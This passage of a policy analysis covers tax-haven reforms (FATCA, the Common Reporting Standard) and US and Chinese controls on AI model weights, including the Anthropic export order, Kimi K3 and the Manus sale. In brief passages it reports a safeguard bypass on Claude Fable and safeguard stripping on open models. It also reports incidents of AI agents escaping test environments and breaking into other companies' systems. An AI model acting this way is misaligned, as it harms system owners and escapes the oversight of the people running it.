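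The evidence for displacement is good but not conclusive. Deposits between banks, which tax evasion does not affect, did not respond to the treaties, so a general decline in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the shift to other havens. But when Johannesen and Zucman controlled for everything that changed in each country and each haven from year to year, they could no longer detect the shift. The figures also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' funds in Switzerland.

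Each saver had to move separately, whereas a single developer outside an agreement on model weights could supply everyone.

### FATCA and the 30 per cent

In March 2010 the US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which made foreign banks identify their American customers without waiting for a request. A bank registers with the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and receives an identification number. It then searches its accounts for signs of an American owner, such as an American birthplace or address, and asks those customers for their tax numbers. Each year it reports their names, balances and income.

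If a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30% and send the money to the IRS. The payer, often an American bank, checks the foreign bank's number against a published list, because it owes the tax itself if it fails to withhold. Withholding began in July 2014.

The 30% applies to all of the bank's American investment income, including income that belongs to non-American clients. Suppose a bank in Zurich holds $1 billion of US government bonds for its clients, at 4% interest. Foreigners normally pay no American tax on the $40 million a year this earns. If the bank stayed out of FATCA, its clients would lose $12 million of it, and most would take their business elsewhere. The bank could not plausibly earn enough from a few hundred secretive Americans to make up for that. In the escape condition, FATCA raised both the loss from exclusion (A)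 and the chance of it (p). It raised p because nobody had to investigate the bank, only check whether it had a number.

Many banks could not comply without breaking secrecy laws at home, so their governments changed those laws and signed agreements with Washington. Under the more common type of agreement, banks report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS. Small states that had resisted the OECD for a decade asked for these agreements to protect their banks.

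FATCA works less well against a bank that registers and then hides accounts. Credit Suisse promised in a 2014 plea deal to disclose its American clients, but according to whistleblowers it went on helping some of them hide more than $300 million. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* also describes the case of Robert Brockman, whom American prosecutors accused of hiding $2.7 billion. He allegedly used companies he had registered as banks, so he was responsible for reporting on himself.

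### The Common Reporting Standard

Campaigners had wanted automatic exchange between all countries since the early 2000s, according to *Doing it automatically* (Cobham, 2020). Cobham runs the Tax Justice Network, one of the groups that campaigned for it. FATCA made such exchange practical, because banks had already built the search systems it required and European Union law entitled member states to ask one another for the same cooperation they gave a country outside the Union. The OECD adopted the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) in 2014, and the first exchanges took place in 2017.

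Under the CRS, a bank asks each customer for their country of tax residence. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank has to identify the people who control it. Each year the bank sends its own tax authority the balances and income of foreign residents, and that authority passes them on to the countries where the customers live. Over 100 countries and territories take part, including Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands. In 2022 they reported about $12.6 trillion.

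The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) has no equivalent of FATCA's 30% withholding tax. Each country supervises its own banks and sets its own penalties, and a tax haven collects no extra tax by enforcing the rules strictly. Peer reviews and the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions put some pressure on governments, but Germany, for example, still cannot audit a bank in Singapore.

Even so, automatic exchange did more than the treaties. *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres*, an OECD study, associates it with a 22% fall in foreigners' deposits in these centres, compared with around 10% for exchange on request. One reason is that moving money from one large haven to another no longer helped. However, in data from havens that report household deposits separately, *Tackling tax evasion* found that households still shifted deposits to havens that had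 not yet joined. It found no shift in a wider group of havens, which publish only a broader total.

A fall in deposits does not show that anyone paid more tax, so studies of individual taxpayers are more convincing. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (Baselgia) finds that the prospect of automatic exchange led 107,000 people in Switzerland to disclose CHF 42.3 billion under an amnesty. *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) finds that people in Norway who become wealthy are now much less likely to send money to offshore banks. It also finds no increase there in the use of complicated ownership structures, which determined evaders would be expected to turn to.

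### How much evasion is left

Before these reforms, owners failed to declare 90% or more of offshore financial wealth. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimates that 27% escaped tax in 2022, about a third of the earlier share.

The estimate starts from Denmark, where researchers could match CRS reports with bank transfers. If a Danish household moved money to or from its own foreign account in two successive years, it must have had the account at the end of the first year, and the foreign bank should have reported the account. In about 30% of cases no report arrived, and weighting the accounts by their likely value gave a similar figure. The Observatory then assumed that 30% of offshore wealth worldwide goes unreported, and made further assumptions about how much of the reported and unreported wealth escapes tax.

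| Scenario | Unreported wealth (30%) that escapes tax | Reported wealth (70%) that escapes tax | Total untaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Central | 90% | 0% | 27% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% |

There is little doubt that evasion fell, since it drops by more than half even in the high scenario. The exact figure is much less certain, because it applies one well-run tax administration's experience to the whole world. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, Boas, Collin and colleagues used totals from 26 countries and found that, in those with the most detailed data, the CRS covered between 38% and 93% of offshore wealth. Under the Observatory's central assumption about unreported money, that would leave between 6% and 56% of offshore wealth untaxed, depending on the country.

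For the saver in the earlier example, a 70% chance of being reported raises the expected loss from at most $5,000 a year to $350,000, if the tax office follows up. But banks that fail to report are not spread at random, and a careful evader can look for one. Other gaps are legal. Someone can buy citizenship or residence in a country that sends data but has chosen not to receive any, and give the bank an address there. The CRS also doesn't cover real estate. Research on England and Wales cited by the EU Tax Observatory suggests that owners may have put about a quarter of the money that left havens after the CRS into real estate. Foreigners owned $136 billion of real estate in Dubai in 2020.

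Poor countries have gained least from automatic exchange. *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, reports that only about a third of middle-income countries and no low-income ones take part. The others stay out mainly because they fear their tax offices could not use the data. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, calculate that 37% of the offshore wealth of sub-Saharan Africans lies outside any automatic exchange, compared with 48% for the Middle East and North Africa and close to zero for Europeans.

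### Why offshore finance kept growing

The Economist published *Offshore finance is thriving despite crackdowns* in May 2026, sixteen years after FATCA. Its main figure is that companies' offshore assets more than doubled between 2010 and 2024, to $64 trillion, according to the "The world this wiki" page *Offshore finance*, an AI-written digest of the magazine's articles. Sharman told World Finance, in *The great offshore tax exodus*, that there is probably more money offshore than ever before.

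This is compatible with a large fall in evasion, because the two figures measure different things. The $64 trillion belongs to companies, such as investment funds and reinsurers, many of which hide nothing from tax offices. The Observatory counts households' offshore financial wealth, which was about $12 trillion in 2022. That total has not shrunk relative to the world economy either, and according to Godar and Vergara it has stayed at around 7% of households' net financial wealth since 2001, while moving from Switzerland towards Asia, Britain and the United States. Evasion can fall without reducing this total, because owners can declare an account in Singapore, for example, and leave the money there.

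Kalyanpur's *The Political Value of Tax Havens* describes offshore centres as places where people choose their courts and property law as well as their tax rate. Nearly all of the world's 3,000 or so bilateral investment treaties let foreign investors sue a government that takes their property. An owner who fears his own government can hold a factory at home through a Cypriot company, and the law then treats him as a foreign investor. When news reports of expropriation in a country increase, its residents set up more offshore companies soon afterwards. So a haven can keep most of its customers after it loses its secrecy, much as Panama kept most of its ships after cleaning up its register.

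Legal tax avoidance also continues. The Observatory estimates that multinational companies shifted about $1 trillion of profit to havens in 2022, which the CRS was not designed to prevent.

### Moving out of American reach

Owners of offshore wealth may want to keep more than tax information from a foreign government. *American Economic Coercion and Elite Re-Globalization* (Crippa and Kalyanpur, 2025) is a study of how these owners respond to American bribery investigations. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act lets US prosecutors charge foreign companies that bribe officials abroad, sometimes on the basis of a slight connection to the United States. In the case against the Luxembourg company Tenaris, the main link was a payment of just over $32,000 through an American correspondent account.

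Crippa and Kalyanpur used leaked records, including the Panama Papers, on nearly 275,000 offshore companies set up between 1980 and 2017. They compared each country where the United States had pursued a bribery case with a weighted mix of countries where it had not, chosen to match the country's trend before the case. After the first case, the number of offshore companies set up from the country more than doubled and stayed high for ten years. Cases that prosecutors dropped or lost had no such effect. The new companies went mainly to havens outside the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members must help with investigations.

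This is the same pattern as after the 2009 treaties, but the evidence about destinations is weaker. The only havens in the data that belong to the convention are Costa Rica, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The British Virgin Islands and Panama do not belong to it, but people might choose them for cheap shell companies rather than to avoid American prosecutors. The leaks also count companies, so they do not measure how much money moved, and they end just as the CRS began.

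### The United States outside its own system

The United States has not joined the CRS. Under FATCA it receives account data from most of the world but sends much less back, and only to countries whose agreements provide for it. American banks do not have to report who owns or controls a company that holds an account. A Mexican or Argentine who holds money in Miami through a shell company may therefore be as well hidden as a Swiss bank's client once was.

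The gap matters most in Latin America, whose residents keep 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Godar and Vergara estimate that automatic exchange could cover 76% of Latin American offshore wealth, but only 44% if wealth in the United States stays effectively secret. Some evidence suggests that deposits moved from havens to the United States after the CRS began, though nobody has measured well how much of that money involves tax evasion.

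Other countries have no equivalent of the 30% charge to use against the United States. They could in principle withhold tax on payments to American banks, but those banks are too important to these countries' economies. The country best able to enforce a rule on others may therefore be the hardest to hold to it. An agreement on model weights led by Washington would face the same difficulty.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a global minimum tax, under which multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% wherever they operate. If a company paid less in one country, its home country could collect the difference, and if the home country did not, other countries could. Congress never adopted the rules. In 2025 it considered a bill with a provision that would have raised taxes on the American income of investors from countries whose taxes the US government judged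 unfair. That June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American groups from the minimum tax, and Congress dropped the provision.

In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries accepted the exemption. These countries may still tax the profits that American companies make within their borders up to 15%, but they no longer collect the difference when those companies pay less elsewhere. The United States won the exemption by threatening to impose a charge on what foreigners earn there, similar to the threat behind FATCA.

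## American controls on weights and the release of Kimi K3

The United States has tried before to keep software inside its borders. In the early 1990s it still classed strong encryption as a munition, and anyone exporting an encryption program needed a State Department licence.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which let ordinary people encrypt their email. He gave it away, someone posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Customs officers began investigating him in 1993 for exporting a munition. People abroad could still get PGP throughout the investigation, which prosecutors closed in January 1996 without charging him.

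The State Department also let people export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but refused to let an engineer named Philip Karn export the same code on a floppy disk. Supporters of the encryption program PGP took advantage of this difference. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned printed volumes of a newer version and turned them back into working software.

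In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. It told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts rarely accept prior restraints, and this one gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and allowed no real review by a judge.

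The court agreed to rehear the case with more judges, which cancelled that ruling before it became settled law. Before those judges could decide, the Commerce Department, which had taken over encryption controls in 1996, dropped most of them. From January 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code online after emailing the government the code's web address. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

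The Commerce Department also had commercial reasons to relax its export controls on encryption. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The same year, RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption without an American licence, which is jurisdictional arbitrage in the strict sense.

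Foreign competitors could catch up in encryption more cheaply than in AI. A good mathematician could write an encryption program from a textbook, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive chips. An export control on weights should therefore last longer than one on encryption, at least until a foreign company has the chips and decides to publish its model's weights.

### The January 2025 rule

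A week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights, ECCN 4E091. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in three months. Developers needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies had trained on advanced American chips.

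The controls applied only to weights that a developer kept private. American export regulations generally exclude freely available information, and BIS followed that principle. It judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a licence requirement could not keep that level of capability from anyone. Each stronger open-weight release, from any country, would therefore have narrowed the controls.

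A developer who needed a licence to send weights to one foreign customer could avoid it by releasing them to everybody. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to guarding a factory "while the blueprints are posted online." The comparison is a little unfair to BIS, which wanted to keep the most powerful private models from reaching China at a time when open-weight models were further behind them. But the rule did not restrict public release, so it would not have applied to Kimi K3 even if Moonshot had trained the model entirely on American chips.

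On May 13, 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce said the rule would have stifled innovation and imposed "burdensome new regulatory requirements."

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Thirteen months later, the same department imposed a much broader control on a single company. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards. Amazon researchers then reported a way to bypass some of those safeguards and get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities.

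On June 12 Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to named Chinese customers. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that day. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

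The order's legal basis was new in two ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also treated use through an API as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

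The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full abilities in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit in the report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the reported capabilities as nothing new. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order withheld an ability that people could already get from a Chinese company.

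Commerce began easing the controls on June 26, when it let Anthropic give Mythos to selected American organisations. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and joint research. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

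Johnson quotes a LinkedIn post by Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush. Padilla wrote that the administration's stumbles on AI policy over two years illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking." The June order is a good example, since Commerce published neither the letter nor a standard that other developers could follow. But the order was a very effective exercise of power. Anthropic had its headquarters in San Francisco and kept the weights on servers it controlled, so one letter cut off users worldwide within hours. Officials could bargain over safeguards while the models were off.

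### Kimi K3

On July 17, less than three weeks after Commerce lifted those controls, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in Beijing. The company said the model's performance approached Fable's, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot published the weights ten days later.

On July 22, five days before Moonshot uploaded K3's weights, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. American rules bar the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of the American model Fable, meaning that it had disguised its access and trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Nvidia's chief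 executive disagreed with the accusation. Kratsios had no way to stop the upload, whether or not the accusation was true.

If Commerce had sent Moonshot a letter on July 28 like the one it sent Anthropic, and Moonshot had obeyed, every copy of K3 that people had made in the first day would still have worked. Moonshot also could not have repaired the safeguards on those copies, whereas Anthropic repaired Fable's for all its users at once by putting a new classifier in front of the model.

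Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for distillation. The Commerce Department could have used its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American suppliers may not serve without a licence. Listing a company makes it harder for that company to buy chips and software, but does not forbid Americans to download what it publishes. Listing may also do little to stop a company from releasing models. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025, but in August 2026 it still published GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time.

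Treasury sanctions would do more damage, because they could freeze Moonshot's assets in the United States, forbid Americans to pay for its API and frighten foreign banks, much as FinCEN's proposal frightened ABLV's customers. But the statute behind most such sanctions bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials." In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked an attempt to ban TikTok under the same statute. No court has decided whether model weights qualify. The government could also make hosting sites and cloud companies liable for offering the model, but this would inconvenience ordinary American users more than people abroad.

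In the escape condition, sanctions would raise A, the loss from exclusion, and a credible threat of sanctions would raise p. Neither could affect K3 after July 27, but either might influence Moonshot's decision about a later model. So far there is no sign of such influence. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after more than three months of accusations.

As of early December, Americans could still lawfully download Kimi K3 and run it in a private business. The federal government's firmest action concerned what its own agencies could use. The administration had also set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He partly attributes this omission to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group for start-ups.

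### The government as a customer

On October 20, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove any they already have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) notes that agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, and that the signed order was dated July 24, three days before the release of Kimi K3's weights. The order does not cover Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer. A December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

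DHS mainly worried that prompts typed into DeepSeek's app would reach servers in China, where the authorities could read them. An agency running the downloaded weights on its own machines would not have this problem. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. This concern is less specific, but it is a better reason for removing local copies.

A month later, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models in the wider economy. Their staff had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of these models. The chairs compare the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a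 $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names five of the report's 12 recommendations:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative
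- set a standard for where models come from
- create an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The bar on contract work would put real pressure on users, because a company with large federal contracts has much more to lose than it saves by choosing a cheap model. Without the bill of materials, officials would struggle to discover that a contractor's chatbot was a renamed copy of Kimi, so p, the user's probability of being caught, would stay low.

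Purchasing rules, however, are a poor answer to some of the dangers the chairs describe. They point out that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. They also report that someone breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring Chinese models from government work could protect agencies from a supplier they distrust, but it would not bind attackers, who would have just as many copies as before.

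Congress was considering two relevant bills. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) that his No Adversarial AI Act would ban all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries on federal systems. That would add Moonshot and Zhipu to DeepSeek, but private users could still download their models. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to American technology, and Mayer Brown takes the bill's existence as a sign that BIS lacked the power it used against Anthropic. The bill might cover a Chinese company that rents restricted chips in another country to train a model. It would not affect an American who downloads the finished weights, because they come from outside the American export system and downloading them brings them into the country.

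### Prohibition and review

In July, during the argument over Kimi K3, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition would make things worse.

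Part of that case is economic. With open weights, a hospital or small firm can run a model suited to its own work, keep its data and avoid depending on one supplier. Competition also lowers prices for everyone. The signatories fear that early restrictions would drive innovation overseas, which is the usual arbitrage argument.

They also argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need models of comparable strength that they can inspect and adapt. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. In an example from that same month, Hugging Face used Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 in its response after an OpenAI agent broke into its systems, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). The commentary adds that an American ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone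 else kept using the models.

Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out computers or build products on free models, and DoorDash is one of the companies the House chairs investigated. These interests don't make them wrong, but in the letter they mostly argue against a total ban and say little about what the government should do with a particular model that makes it much easier to build a pathogen or shut down a power grid. The value of open models to defenders depends on how quickly people can repair what an attacker might exploit. At best, they can patch software in days, but they have no comparably quick fix for a new virus.

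MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models as a class is a terrible idea. He argues that they should still go through the same risk review as closed models, because they can cause the same kinds of harm. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped its test environment and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing version 1.1 but not version 1.2. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's site.

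Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so testing the original version reveals little about the version a criminal will run. MacCarthy answers this objection by saying that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is his weakest point, since a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and suspend the customer. It would be better for reviewers to test the model with its safeguards removed, which would measure the capabilities an attacker would have. If they did this before release, an American developer could still decide, or be required, to keep the weights private.

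Review therefore requires prohibiting at least the worst models, and MacCarthy accepts that a ban on those that fail is necessary. He compares it with laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which people break but which still reduce access. Most users get weights from a large hosting site or run models on a large cloud service, and American law can reach many of those companies, so a ban might keep a dangerous model from careless or mildly curious users. It would do less against a capable attacker, who needs only one copy. MacCarthy looks to cooperation with China to address developers and computers outside the United States, and he thinks Washington would have more leverage if it made safety compliance a condition of access to the American market.

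Under his proposal, Meta would have to submit Muse Spark 1.2 for review before releasing it and could face penalties at home if it refused. Moonshot could ignore the review and publish from Beijing, though it could lose some American business. If China did not cooperate, the United States would have the most control over American companies' open models, which already trail the best Chinese ones on Raschka's index.

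### Are weights speech?

American release rules also face a constitutional challenge that Chinese or European ones do not. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and opponents of a licensing law could argue that publishing weights is speech and that requiring a licence beforehand is a prior restraint. They could argue that courts must therefore examine the requirement strictly, and that the government cannot show it would do enough good to justify the burden.

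The claim that weights are speech is the most disputed. Its supporters begin with *Bernstein* and *Junger*, but both cases concerned source code, which programmers write and read, while nobody can learn much by reading K3's 2.8 trillion numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues instead that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it admits that the point is contestable. Rozenshtein's reading fits *Bernstein* better, because that court relied on cryptographers' use of code to communicate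 with one another.

Opponents of a release rule might not need to show that the file itself is speech, because people use it to produce and read text. *AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026) relies on the right of Americans to receive information from any source, and on the choices developers make when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. The right to receive matters most for foreign models. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot probably could not sue over a ban on K3, but an American who wanted to download it could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made people ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

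Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* doubts that a model's outputs are communication between people, since ChatGPT can name a favourite Beatle that nobody at OpenAI would choose. The essay still accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could violate the First Amendment.

If the First Amendment does apply, a pre-publication licence like the one condemned in *Bernstein* would be hard to defend, but Congress could write a better one. The Supreme Court said in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, that licensing officials must decide quickly and that applicants must get a prompt ruling from a judge. The June letter to Anthropic had none of these protections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building them into any licensing of weights, whether or not weights turn out to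 be speech. That seems sensible, because the delay would do the government little harm, while losing in court could end the whole licensing system.

How strictly a court would examine the law depends on what Congress was trying to prevent. Courts nearly always strike down laws that target ideas, as a ban on models that express Chinese propaganda would, but they usually apply a milder test to laws that target a function, such as a ban on models that can carry out cyberattacks. The Supreme Court used the milder test in January 2025, when it unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. It relied mainly on the risk that China would collect data about Americans. The ruling helps a government that wants to restrict Chinese apps, but K3's weights on an American server send no data to China, so officials would have to prove a different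 danger.

Even under the milder test, the government has to show that the danger is real and that its law would materially reduce it. A law that is easy to evade is therefore harder to defend in court, as well as less effective in practice. Lawyers defending a ban on the release of Amazon's Ergo, for example, would have to explain what the ban achieved while anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their case would be much easier to make if China had agreed to a similar restriction.

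## Chinese controls on developers who publish or move abroad

Moonshot could ignore the US government when it published Kimi K3, but not the Chinese government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk. In 2026, China used this home-state power against an AI company that had already left the country. China also proposed a rule that would treat publishing a leading model's weights as an export.

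### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, such as researching a market or building a website, with little supervision. A Chinese start-up launched it in March 2025. The start-up built only the software around the models, which came from other companies and included Anthropic's Claude.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Guangzhou magazine, describes what happened next. In the summer of 2025 the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation. In April 2026 the office in China's state planning agency that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced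 that the arrangement was over and that it was independent again.

American rules were probably part of the reason Manus moved to Singapore. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since January 2025 the US government has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. 荣 is more critical, saying that Manus developed its technology in China, set up a shell company in Singapore and packaged the result for a large American company. The Fudan Development Institute, a think tank in Shanghai, called this "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that Manus had tried to wash off its Chinese origin.

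The office acted under China's rules on the security review of foreign investment, which came into force in January 2021. They cover direct and indirect purchases of Chinese companies and assets, and require the parties to report deals in sensitive fields such as key technologies before going ahead. If the office prohibits a deal that the buyer has already completed, the buyer has to sell what it bought and restore the earlier position, and no court can review the decision.

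Rules on investment in China are an odd basis for blocking the sale of a company in Singapore. The decision is easier to justify because the rules cover "indirect" investment, and whoever buys a foreign parent company also buys any Chinese business or technology it owns. But the office did not explain in its brief public notice how it had applied the rules. When the commerce ministry announced its own inquiry in January, it also mentioned the laws on technology exports and on Chinese investment abroad, either of which might have fitted the case better.

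### What gave Beijing a hold

China could not enforce the order directly in Singapore, so its leverage came from what the company and the buyer still had, or might want, in China. The founders, who are Chinese citizens, were probably the most important source of that leverage. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had called two of them to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. Meta also had revenue at stake. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad, which brought Meta about $18 billion in 2024, several times the price of Manus.

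Nobody outside the talks knows how much each of these mattered. In the escape condition from the first section, C − c > M + pA, Manus's cost of moving to Singapore (M) was small, but the people who moved left a great deal within China's reach (A). Unlike a ship that changes its flag, people who move may have relatives in the old country and may need to return for meetings.

The Manus case is weaker evidence about releasing weights than it first appears. A sale takes months and needs a buyer with its own interests to protect, and the parties can legally reverse it, even if Meta's engineers remember what they learned. Publication takes a few hours. If Manus had trained a model and uploaded the weights from Singapore in 2025, the order of April 2026 would have come too late.

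Beijing would also have less of a hold on founders who had left with their families for good, or who had started the company abroad. Founders could learn from Manus to leave earlier, before they have developed anything in China. The government has also tried to make that harder. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on July 1, 2026, and 荣 describes them as a way to control where Chinese AI companies take their people and their shares. A separate list would define which technologies the state wants to keep.

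### Three tests for a large model

China has a catalogue of technologies whose export is either prohibited or restricted, meaning that it requires a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added content-recommendation technology to the restricted list. That gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

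On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until November 15, and the draft additions have no legal force yet. But the announcement also created a duty, effective the same day, to register exports of the listed technologies.

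Under the draft, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests, as 荣 reports them:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

The first number is the same as in the American rule of January 2025. On its own it would miss much of what Chinese companies make. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and many large models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. With 50 billion parameters in use and 33 trillion tokens, which is close to what DeepSeek has described for its V4 Pro model, the total is

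6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵

or a tenth of the threshold. The size test catches models that spread a modest amount of computing over a very large number of parameters. A developer could stay just under it with 1.9 trillion, but if the model was good enough it would still meet the ranking test.

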